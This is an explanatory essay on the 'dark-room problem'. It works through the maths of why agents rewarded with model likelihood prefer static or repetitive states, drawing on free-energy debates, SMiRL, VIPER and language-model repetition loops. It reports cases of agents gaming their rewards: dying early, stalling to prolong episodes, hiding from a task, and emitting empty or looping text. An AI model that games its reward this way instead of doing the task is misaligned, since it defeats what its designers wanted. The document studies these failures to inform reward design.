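# The dark-room problem: why agents rewarded for likely observations seek static or repetitive states

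## Likelihood as a reward, and where the name "dark room" comes from

The dark-room problem is that an agent, living or artificial, trying to make its observations as predictable as possible can succeed by staying where nothing happens. The name comes from a dispute about theories of the brain. The same problem arises in machine learning when engineers reward an agent for observations to which a trained model assigns a high probability.

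In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. The agent receives a number called the reward after each step, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Usually an engineer writes the reward by hand, such as a point for each ball returned and a penalty for each fall. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) describes this work as laborious and prone to undesirable outcomes, and derives the reward from recordings instead.

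Their method, VIPER, relies on a generative model, which is a model that assigns a probability to every possible observation or sequence of observations. A language model is one example: given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A video predictor does the same for the next frame. The engineer first trains the model on expert text or expert video. Then the agent acts, and after each step the engineer looks up the probability that the model gave to what the agent in fact observed, and pays out its logarithm:

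r = ln p(next observation | past observations)

The vertical bar means "given". This is a likelihood reward. It requires a record of what the experts wrote or what the camera filmed, but not of the actions the experts took. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The rewards from one episode therefore add up to the log-probability of everything the agent observed after the start. Training on this reward alone pushes the policy towards the most probable sequences it can bring about, which may be quite unlike a typical sample from the model.

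### Four quantities

The log-likelihood of an observation is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An observation with probability 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.99 has −0.01 nats. For discrete observations, such as words, the log-likelihood is never above zero.

Surprisal is the log probability with its sign reversed, so an observation with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. People who write about the brain often call it "surprise". They mean improbability under a model, which usually accompanies the feeling of surprise but is distinct from it.

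The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal, under that distribution, of outcomes drawn from it. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has zero.

KL divergence measures how far the agent's distribution q departs from the model's distribution p. It is defined as KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the possible outcomes, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If the agent's coin lands heads nine times in ten and the model describes a fair coin, the divergence is 0.368 nats.

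One identity ties these together. The average surprisal of the agent's observations, as scored by the model, equals the entropy of those observations plus their divergence from the model:

average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

In the coin example, the entropy of the observations (0.325) and their divergence from the model (0.368) add up to the average surprisal (0.693). An agent can lower its average surprisal by making its observations less varied, by making them match the model more closely, or both. Much of the debate about dark rooms is over which of these a surprise-minimising agent would do.

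### The objection and the first answers

The quarrel began with the free-energy principle, a theory due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It starts from the observation that a living thing can survive only in a narrow range of states. A fish out of water has left that range, and for a fish the state is improbable. On the theory, organisms persist by keeping the long-run average surprisal of their sensations low, through both perception and action. ("Free energy" is an upper bound on surprisal which, unlike surprisal itself, a brain could plausibly compute.)

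Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) report in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that when friends and colleagues first hear this idea, they invariably object that it means they should "head for a dark room and stay there". They agree that this describes going to bed, but reply that nobody can stay there indefinitely, because dehydration and low blood sugar are surprising states.

That answer has a flaw. In *The Dark Room Problem*, a short critique from 2020, Sun and Firestone follow the philosopher Colin Klein in pointing out that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, since it grows steadily until the creature dies. A creature that cares only about prediction has no reason to get up and eat, unless its predictions rule out starvation from the start.

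*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives the fuller answer as a dialogue between Christopher Thornton as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Andy Clark as a philosopher. Thornton raises a dilemma about where an agent's probabilities come from, since surprisal depends on them. If they are only the frequencies with which the agent has received different sense data, its best policy is to block out its senses or move to the least stimulating place within reach. If the agent may instead interpret the world in any way, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory becomes true by definition.

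Friston replies that the objection confuses two entropies. The first, H(s), depends only on the sensations s, and a dark room does make it small. The second, H(s|m), is average surprisal relative to the creature's model m, and this is the one that organisms minimise. A dark room offers low surprisal "if, and only if" evolution or development has fitted the creature to predict and inhabit it, as with cave-dwelling animals. A creature whose model predicts a rich and changing world will be surprised by the dark room and will leave at the first opportunity. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the whole problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise".

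In the notation above, H(s) is the first term of the identity and H(s|m) is the entire sum. An agent that sits still brings the entropy to zero, but the divergence from a model that expects varied observations can still be very large.

### Is the reply empty?

Sun and Firestone accept that this reply explains why the creature leaves the room, but they object that it could explain any behaviour in the same way. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they will not stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's explanation of talking to oneself as "self-reinforcement", which Noam Chomsky said was either false or trivially true. Their second puzzle is that when a prediction does not match the world, a creature can change either one, and changing the prediction is often easier. A thirsty creature could simply stop predicting that it will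 drink.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms carry optimistic predictions, some of them very hard to revise. During a famine, the body keeps predicting adequate glucose, and the mismatch drives the search for food. Other predictions are easier to revise, as when a child who thinks she is a mathematical whiz learns that she is not and changes her mind. Whether the organism acts or updates a prediction depends on how firmly it holds that prediction. Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising expected free energy over a long horizon gains from information, because what it learns now lowers its prediction error later. It therefore leaves the room to explore, even though its errors rise for a while.

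In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat, so that every bodily prediction comes true, and doubt that anyone would stay. They also argue that "optimistic" only means "as the creature desires", which brings back the desires that the theory had set out to replace. They object that Seth and colleagues don't specify whether "long" means a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species. They also describe a man who predicts that he will drink too much tonight. If predictions work as goals, he ought to drink more to make the prediction true, but he may instead bring less cash and ask his friends to watch him.

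This argument is still unsettled as it applies to minds. The essay *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* finds the objection repeated in a recent book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and gives the same answer as Friston, that surprise is always relative to a model.

### The reply as a claim about a trained model

For engineers, the charge of emptiness mostly doesn't apply. Nobody can read off the probabilities that a human brain gives to dark rooms, so "we predict that we will leave" sounds like a redescription. But anyone with access to a video predictor or a language model can compute the probabilities it assigns. The reply from prior expectations then becomes a factual claim that the model assigns a lower log-likelihood to static scenes than to the wanted behaviour, which may be true of some models but not others.

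A model trained on busy experts can still give a higher total reward for facing a blank wall than for working. Suppose a robot works in a cluttered workshop, and the model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over 20 possible next frames. A hundred steps of work then earn about −300 nats. If the robot instead turns to face a blank wall, the turn earns −6.9 nats, because experts hardly ever do this and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. But the reward is conditional on the past, and once the last few frames show a blank wall, another such frame is likely. If the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the remaining 99 steps earn −0.51 nats each, and the whole episode earns about −57. Work would earn more only if the model gave another frame of wall a probability below roughly 0.05, which is unlikely for a model trained on thousands of hours of video in which each frame usually resembles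 the last.

The surprise of entering a dark room is separate from the surprise of remaining in one, and the reply works only if the second is high. Friston's own football example suggests it may not be, since the spectator at the empty ground is surprised only until he finds an explanation, such as having come a day early. Recent frames play the same role for a model that remembers them, because they make the next frame of a static scene predictable. In practice, Escontrela and colleagues found that their video model gave high likelihoods to stationary trajectories of a robot arm until they lowered the frame rate.

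The example of the man who expects to drink too much applies here too, because a likelihood reward doesn't distinguish between what experts do and what anyone wants done. If the recordings contain long pauses, pausing is probable and the reward favors it. The answer from curiosity doesn't carry over on its own, because ln p has no term for information gained. An agent with this reward explores only as far as exploring leads to more probable observations.

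Thornton illustrates the dependence on the model with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimise surprisal, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first computes probabilities from light and three-dimensional shape, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. The second uses the statistics of the image itself, registers almost no surprisal and does nothing. The third uses only local texture, for which plain pink is improbable, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has something like human knowledge of the world, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. None of them films the match. The third robot's behaviour shows that a degenerate state need not be dark or plain.

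Friston answers that, for a given environment, one of all possible models has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or the robots' designer would select it. A reward designer cannot rely on this argument, because training selects a video model for how well it predicts expert recordings, not for how it scores a robot staring at a wall.

### Frozen and refitted models

The discussion so far has assumed a frozen reward model, meaning one that stays fixed while the agent learns. A frozen model corresponds to what Schwartenbeck and colleagues call goal priors, which are fixed and do not depend on sensory input. Freezing the model also settles Sun and Firestone's second puzzle by assumption, because the agent can no longer remove a mismatch by changing the prediction and can only act differently.

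Some methods instead refit the model to the agent's own experience. *SMiRL* (2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", describes an agent that earns more reward for states that are familiar from its history in the current episode. This agent implements the first horn of Thornton's dilemma, in which the probabilities are the frequencies of the agent's own data.

As the engineer refits p to the agent's observations, p approaches q and the divergence term in the identity shrinks towards zero. This leaves H(q), the entropy of the agent's own observations, which the agent minimises by observing the same thing for ever. Once the workshop robot has faced the wall long enough for the model to fit what it sees, its penalty per step is almost zero, however improbable walls were in the expert data. If the model also takes the order of observations into account, a short cycle repeated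 without variation does just as well as a motionless scene. The reply from prior expectations doesn't apply here, because refitting has overwritten them.

Whether this is a problem depends on the environment. *SMiRL* acknowledges that in static environments such an agent may trivially find low-entropy policies. It aims the method at unstable environments, where the agent must act against constant disturbances to keep its state steady. A novelty-seeking agent can stay idle there, because its surroundings change without its help. But the SMiRL method loses this advantage if the agent has somewhere to hide. In *Information is Power* (2021), an empty "dark" room sits beside a busy one, in which two particles move about until the agent tags them and stops them. The SMiRL-type agent frequently hides in the dark room and leaves the particles moving. An agent that instead minimises the entropy of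 its beliefs about the hidden state of the world, including the particles, seeks them out and stops them.

Machine-learning definitions of a dark room tend to fit the refitted case. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) defines one as a state with minimal emission entropy, meaning that the observations it produces vary as little as possible. This definition doesn't mention a reward model, and doesn't need to when the model is refitted, but it can mislead in both directions when the model is frozen. A perfectly still scene may score badly if the model gives stillness a low probability, and a flickering one may score very well if the model predicts that kind of flicker. A common compromise between the two cases is to train the reward model on expert data first and occasionally fine-tune it on the agent's recordings. Each round of fine-tuning that includes stretches of idling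 raises the probability the model gives to idling, and so raises the reward for idling in the next round.

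## Working out which behaviour the reward favours

Fine-tuning on idle footage makes idling pay better, but a frozen reward model can favour idling from the start, and a designer can often find this out with pencil and paper. With q and p now standing for distributions over whole sequences of observations, the agent's average reward per episode is

E_q[ln p] = Σ q ln p = Σ q ln q − Σ q ln(q/p) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

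where E_q stands for an average over the agent's own sequences. The middle step only adds and subtracts Σ q ln q. The result is the earlier identity for average surprisal with its sign reversed.

An engineer who wants the agent to act like the experts would maximise −KL(q‖p), which is highest when q equals p. The likelihood reward contains that term, but it also contains −H(q), which lowers the reward by one nat for every nat of entropy in the agent's own observations. Escontrela and colleagues reach the same split by starting from the goal of matching their video model's distribution. To do that, an agent has to earn a high likelihood reward and also keep its observations varied, so they add a bonus for variety.

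Without such a bonus, the entropy penalty can remove all variety. The reward E_q[ln p] is an average of the scores ln p, weighted by q, so it can't exceed the highest score. If nothing limits the agent's choice, the best q puts all its weight on the mode, the single most probable sequence. The entropy of q is then zero, and its divergence from the model equals the surprisal of that sequence. A perfect imitator, with q = p, has no divergence, but its penalty is the model's full entropy, which is the average surprisal of sequences drawn from the model. The mode has the lowest surprisal of any sequence, so the imitator's reward is never higher than that of an agent at the mode, and the two are equal only if the model gives every sequence it allows the same probability.

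### A coin and its most probable sequence

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Suppose an agent controls how the coin falls and earns the log-likelihood of each toss under this model. The table gives its average reward for three behaviours.

| Agent's share of heads | Entropy per toss | Divergence per toss | Reward per toss | Reward for 1,000 tosses |
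|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as the model has it) | 0.673 | 0 | −0.673 | −673 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.092 | −0.592 | −592 |
| 1.0 (all heads) | 0 | 0.511 | −0.511 | −511 |

As the agent moves towards all heads, its divergence from the model grows, but its entropy shrinks by more. The reward rises linearly, by about 0.04 nats per toss for each 0.1 increase in the proportion of heads, so the agent has no reason to stop at 0.6 or any other proportion below 1.

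All heads is about 10^70 times more probable than any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But only one sequence is all heads, while more than 10^290 have exactly 600 heads. Someone tossing this coin would get all heads about once in 10^222 attempts. About 95% of real runs would be typical sequences, scoring between −686 and −660 nats, close to the model's entropy. The agent scores −511, far higher than a real run could be expected to score.

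The same is true of images. Escontrela and colleagues point out that the most likely image under a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is often plain background with no digit, although the collection contains no such image. *Parallel WaveNet* (2017) addresses the problem in sound. It trains a fast speech generator, the "student", to match a slower one, the "teacher", by minimising the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. That divergence includes the student's entropy, a term the paper calls vital because it stops the student from collapsing to the teacher's most likely output, which isn't a good sample of speech.

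### Two rooms

An agent chooses one action at a time, so it can't pick a whole sequence of observations as it would pick an image, and many sequences are out of its reach. An example with two rooms is enough to work out what it does.

Suppose the expert recordings show people working at a bench. At each step they stay at work with probability 0.99, and the camera records one of eight equally likely frames. With probability 0.01 they go into an unlit store room, and the rest of the recording is black. A model that has learned these recordings perfectly gives each work frame a probability of 0.99/8, so the reward for a step of work is −2.089 nats. The reward for entering the dark room is −4.605 nats, received once, and the reward for every later dark frame is 0 because that frame is certain.

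After one step, the agent at work is ahead, with a total reward of −2.09 against −4.61 for the agent in the dark room. It is still ahead after two steps, with −4.18, but falls behind after three, with −6.27. After a hundred steps it has −209, while the agent in the dark room still has −4.61. As with the blank wall in the workshop, the agent in the dark room is penalised only once, on entering.

Most training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Working forever is then worth −2.089/(1 − γ), and entering the dark room at once is worth −4.605. The two are equal when γ is about 0.55, and entering is worth more at any higher γ. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, working is worth −209, so it would be the better option only if the model gave the entry a probability below about 10^−91.

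The decomposition separates the reward lost to entropy from the reward lost to divergence. Over a hundred steps of uninterrupted work, the agent's observations have an entropy of 207.9 nats and a divergence from the model of only 1.0, which arises because the model assigns some probability to leaving at each step and the agent never leaves. For the agent in the dark room, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 4.6. The working agent therefore scores about 204 nats lower, although its behaviour is much closer to the experts'. A faithful copy of the experts would work for about a hundred steps, on average, before entering the dark room. But for any recording longer than two steps, the most probable sequence is to enter immediately, even though only one expert in a hundred does so.

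The worker can't raise its reward by varying its behaviour less at the bench. If it always produced the same one of the eight frames, its entropy would fall by 2.079 nats per step, but its divergence would rise by the same amount because the model spreads its probability across all eight, so its reward would still be −2.089. To get a higher reward, the agent has to go somewhere the model's prediction of the next frame is more certain. Escontrela and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, noting that the agent may prefer states that reduce the video model's uncertainty when the environment is random or the demonstrators are inconsistent.

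The same arithmetic applies to any pair of situations. Let w be the surprisal of a step of work, c the surprisal of entering the static state, d the surprisal of each further step there, and T the number of steps in the episode. Without discounting, the static state wins when

c − w < (T − 1)(w − d)

The left side is the extra penalty for entering the state, and the right side is the total penalty the agent avoids afterwards. The agent will end up there only if it can reach the state and stay in it, and if the penalty avoided outweighs the penalty for entering. The problem disappears if someone locks the store room, or if a colleague fetches the agent back after each dark frame and the model has learned to predict this. In the second case, each trip carries a penalty of 4.605 nats on entry and 2.079 for the frame on return, an average of 3.34 per step, so working gives a higher average reward.

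Relying on a large penalty for entering the dark room is riskier, because the penalty needed to deter the agent grows with the length of the episode. In ten steps, the agent can collect enough reward to make up for an entry with a probability of one in a billion. Only a probability of exactly zero would keep it out at every episode length, and the neural networks used as reward models almost never assign one.

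A reward model that scores each frame on its own gives the same reward for entering the dark room as for staying there, and that reward depends only on how common dark frames are in the recordings. In this example, the dark room earns more reward than working from the first step if more than a ninth of the footage is black, because each dark frame is then more probable than any of the eight work frames. Escontrela and colleagues expect a reward without context to produce stationary behaviour on many tasks. Such a reward favours whichever frame is most common, for as long as the agent can keep it on screen.

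### Surroundings that won't stay still

The experiments in *SMiRL* use environments where the agent can't hold a predictable state without effort. The reward model is a simple distribution, refitted during each episode. The policy receives the distribution's parameters as an input, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

One test used a small version of Tetris, with a board four squares wide and ten high and pieces made of three squares. The distribution records how often a block has filled each square. If the agent drops pieces carelessly, the pile grows into squares that had been empty, which is surprising. Clearing rows keeps the board familiar. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for death. In the shooting game VizDoom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged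 robot sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it. The game results are averages over six training runs, and the robot results are averages over twelve.

Agents that seek novelty did badly in the same environments. In Tetris, they built more and more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse during training. In the cliff and pedestal tasks, they made the robot jump off. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up to this work, defines the two rewards as the same quantity with opposite signs. An agent that seeks likely states earns the log-likelihood of each state under the states seen so far, and an agent that seeks novelty earns the negative of that value.

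*SMiRL* also proposes a way to measure which kind of environment an agent is in. It compares an agent trained to minimise the entropy of its states and an agent trained to seek novelty with one that acts at random. The "relative entropy gap" is the sum of two differences: the novelty-seeker's entropy minus the random agent's, and the minimiser's entropy minus the random agent's, which is usually negative. A negative sum means that the minimiser can lower entropy below the random agent's level by more than the novelty-seeker can raise it above that level.

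| Environment | Relative entropy gap |
|---|---|
| Assault (Atari) | −45.6 |
| DefendTheLine (VizDoom) | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (VizDoom) | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | −8.3 |
| Carnival (Atari) | −2.7 |
| River Raid (Atari) | 0.3 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 14.3 |

On this basis, *SMiRL* predicts that the method will do well on games with clearly negative gaps and poorly on most Atari games. The measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how well the agents trained. In River Raid, the agent trained to minimise entropy ended with more of it than the random agent, and each figure comes from only three runs. Second, it measures how far an agent can calm its surroundings, which may or may not help with the task. In Assault, which has the largest negative gap, the agent shot ships well but hid at the left of the screen.

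Another *SMiRL* experiment closely resembles the two rooms. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room that they can't enter lies beyond doors whose positions change in every episode. The trained agent accepts more surprise early in the episode, while it looks for the doors, in exchange for much less later in the safe room, as the arithmetic predicts. It found the room only with an added bonus for visiting new places. The reward favours the safe room for the same reason that it favours the unlit store room, but *SMiRL* counts this as a success because its designers wanted the agent to escape.

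### Switching the obstacles off

Sometimes the agent can make its surroundings predictable by changing them, without learning any skill. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, set out to make robots easier for people nearby to anticipate. They train an agent to maximise its task reward minus k times its entropy rate, which is the average entropy per step over an endless run. In one version of the method, this amounts to replacing the task reward R with

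R + k ln P(next state | current state, action)

where P is a model of the environment that the agent learns as it goes. The second term is a likelihood reward with weight k. Because P describes how the environment really responds, an accurate P leaves no divergence for the agent to reduce, only entropy. And because P takes the action as given, acting at random costs nothing in itself. The agent pays when the environment responds unpredictably to what it did. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that some deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible entropy rate, so an agent that cares only about this quantity gains nothing by varying its behaviour.

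In one test, a robot crosses a grid with moving obstacles and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It can first press a switch that stops the obstacles, which lowers its reward to 0.95. An agent trained on the task reward alone tries to dodge the obstacles, while the agent with the predictability term consistently stops them before crossing. In a second test, part of the floor is slippery and makes the robot spin in a random direction with probability 0.35, and the agent with the predictability term consistently goes around it.

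These choices are sensible for a robot in a factory and have little downside. They would be bad if the robot's task centred on the moving things, such as customers in a shop. Only the task reward R distinguishes these cases, and a pure likelihood reward doesn't include R.

In a driving simulator, the agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. Average speed on the highway fell from 5.62 to 5.05 in the simulator's units. Reward per step fell, but total reward rose slightly because episodes lasted longer. The reward can also favour fast movement, which a designer looking only for stillness would miss. On a roundabout, the agents drove through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and driving fast got them out of it sooner.

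How much task reward the agent loses depends on k and on the task. With k at 0.5, a simulated four-legged robot stayed up for 986 steps, compared with 808 for one trained without the extra term, but its task reward fell from 3,014 to 1,218. Its entropy rate also fell, from 0.52 to −6.44. The entropy of a continuous quantity, such as a joint angle, can be negative. With k at 0.25, the reward of a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah rose from 5,192 to 5,687, though results varied so much between runs that the gain may be chance.

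### Sign and length

All of this assumes that the agent can't end the episode. If it can, the sign of the reward matters as much as its size. Adding a constant b to the reward at every step adds b times T to the total over an episode of T steps. This doesn't change which behaviour is best if every episode has the same length, but if the agent controls the length, a large enough positive constant makes it prolong the episode and a large enough negative one makes it finish early, whatever else the reward contains.

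For text, the reward always penalises length, because the log-likelihood of a token (a word or piece of a word) is never positive. Suppose a text generator's reward is the total log-likelihood of what it writes, and an ordinary token has a log-likelihood of −2 nats. A fifty-token answer scores −100. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text immediately, the empty answer scores −6.9, and the generator learns to write nothing.

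*SMiRL* reports that its VizDoom agent learned to die as soon as possible, because dying returned it to a familiar starting state. The experimenters had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent learned to lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the experimenters reset the board after each loss without ending the episode or clearing the agent's record of past states. Playing without dying became the best policy only after these changes removed the benefit of losing. The robots depended less on such measures. With fixed episode lengths, they still learned to avoid falling in the cliff and pedestal tasks, although they had trouble with the harder treadmill task.

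With positive rewards, the agent has the opposite incentive. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, trained a robot arm to open a microwave, fold a cloth and wipe a counter. A model trained on videos of people predicts how points on the relevant object will move. The reward, which is not a likelihood, is between 0 and 1 at each step and depends on how well the real motion matches the prediction. During testing, the robot delayed finishing, because finishing ended the episode, and kept handling the objects to collect more reward. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted one from the reward, so that it ran from −1 to 0.

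Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step can change which behaviour scores higher. In a made-up example, one robot opens the microwave in 20 steps, earning 0.8 per step, and another fiddles with the door for 100 steps, earning 0.5 per step. Before the subtraction, the quick robot earns 16 in total and the slow one 50. After it, they earn −4 and −50. Each robot's movements, and how well they match the model, are the same before and after.

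Subtracting one suits a task where success ends the episode, but it can backfire if failure ends it too. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that, where an episode can end in several ways, heavy penalties may lead the agent to end it as quickly as possible without finishing the task. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for passing as the expert. Researchers in that field call the incentive to prolong an episode survival bias and the incentive to end it early termination bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues for rewards that can be positive or negative. In an idealised case, the agent gets a fixed reward for each expert-like action and an equal penalty for any other, so it gains nothing by looping or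 by ending the episode early.

These biases can also make a bad method look good if it is tested only on a task where the bias happens to favour the correct behaviour. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes an environment with three states in which the agent can either go back and forth until time runs out or move to a state that ends the episode. In one version every step is worth +1, and in the other −1. A method that gives every state a negative reward fails on the first version but does very well on the second, where ending the episode early is correct.

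For continuous observations, the designer may not know whether the reward will be positive or negative, because the model gives a probability density, which can exceed one and so have a positive logarithm. Suppose a robot holds its hand at a fixed height, and the model describes that height with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one centimetre. If the recordings give heights in metres, each step at the centre of the curve gives a reward of +3.69 nats, and the robot should hold on for as long as possible. If they give heights in millimetres, the same step gives −3.22 nats, and the robot should end the episode as soon as it can. Changing the units adds a constant to the reward at every step. This doesn't affect which behaviour the reward favours when all episodes have the same length, which is the simplest reason to fix the length during training.

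For text, rewarding the average log-likelihood per token instead of the total removes the penalty for longer answers, but it encourages padding. If an answer has fifty tokens at −2 each, and the agent adds fifty almost certain tokens at −0.01 each, the total falls slightly, from −100 to −100.5, while the average improves from −2 to about −1. An agent rewarded for the average will therefore keep adding predictable text for as long as it can find any.

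## Why repeated text scores high under a language model

Predictable text of this kind is easy to find because a language model gives a high probability to almost any phrase that the text already contains several times. When researchers trying to get models to write well searched for the most probable text, they found either text that repeated in a loop or no text.

### From tokens to a score

At each position in a text, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. As before, the score of a finished text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start, "cat" 0.01 after "The", "slept" 0.2 after "The cat", and the end-of-text token 0.1 after "The cat slept". The text then scores −3.0 − 4.6 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −11.5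 nats.

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly one, so every added token lowers the probability of the whole text, if only slightly. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so a phrase can raise the probability of whatever follows it, including another copy of itself.

To generate text with the model, the engineer needs a decoding rule, which picks the next token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial texts and extends them all. Neither is certain to find the most probable text, and there are too many candidates to check them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe.

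### When the best translation is no translation

Stahlberg and Byrne found the optimum anyway. Because each added token lowers the score, their search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one. They ran the search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German translation model. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

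| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the best score | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences. The usual search methods produced usable translations only because they failed to find the highest-scoring output. A larger and better model still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty for those over 40 tokens.

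Forbidding very short outputs did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the best-scoring ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. But when they required the same length as the human translation, exact search reached a BLEU score of 37.9 on the sentences it could finish, against 37.0 for beam search. So the most probable translation of the right length was a good one. Dividing the score by the number of tokens also brought the length back to normal, though BLEU was slightly lower, at 36.4.

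Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty outputs as a failure of the model. Yoshida (2023) argues in *MAP's not dead yet* that a perfect model could have the same fault, because a tiny amount of low-entropy noise in the training data is enough to make the most probable output degenerate. If one translation in 100,000 is missing from the data, a model that has learned this exactly gives the empty output a log-probability of −11.5 nats. A good translation of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores −20.8. The empty output scores higher because all the missing translations are the same empty string, while the good ones share their probability among a huge number of different wordings. Using exact search, Yoshida found that the most probable outputs of a given length were more fluent and more on topic than the most probable outputs overall, for both translation models and general language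 models.

### Human text and beam-search text

Free continuation of a text leaves more room for loops than translation, which has to follow a source sentence. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web pages and had it write up to 200 more tokens. They generated 5,000 passages and compared decoding rules with each other and with the human originals. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so the table also gives that average in nats. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

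| Text | Perplexity | Log-likelihood per token | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.36% |

Text from greedy decoding and beam search scores about 2.1 nats per token higher than text written by people. Beam search loops less often than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduced loops largely by producing shorter texts. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns, beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and with widths of 64 or more it produced no text.

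Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length and even when the phrase was random. In human text, by contrast, the probability of successive tokens jumps up and down and seldom stays high for long. They suspected that this is a property of language itself, since people avoid stating the obvious, so they doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

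### Each copy raises the probability of the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this rise in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, and repeated each sentence 100 times. They compared the probability of the same token in different copies. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

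In all three sets, a single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The average probability then kept rising with each copy until it levelled off. This happened even with random sentences, but the probability rose faster and higher for ordinary sentences and for sentences that were probable to begin with. This makes repetition a problem for any method that maximises likelihood, because such methods generate probable sentences. In the Wikipedia text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

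Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After one copy, the typical token already had a probability above 0.9 in every model. After 200 copies, the odds in favour of the loop's next token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 65 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

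### Twenty copies against 200 tokens of prose

A small calculation shows how much repetition can raise the score. Suppose a ten-token sentence appears 20 times, for a total of 200 tokens. The first copy is assumed to score −2.52 nats per token, the figure Holtzman and colleagues measured for ordinary human prose. The probabilities for the later copies are illustrative.

| Copy | Probability of each token | Log-likelihood of the copy |
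|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 (measured average for prose) | −25.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −6.9 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.99 | −0.1 each |

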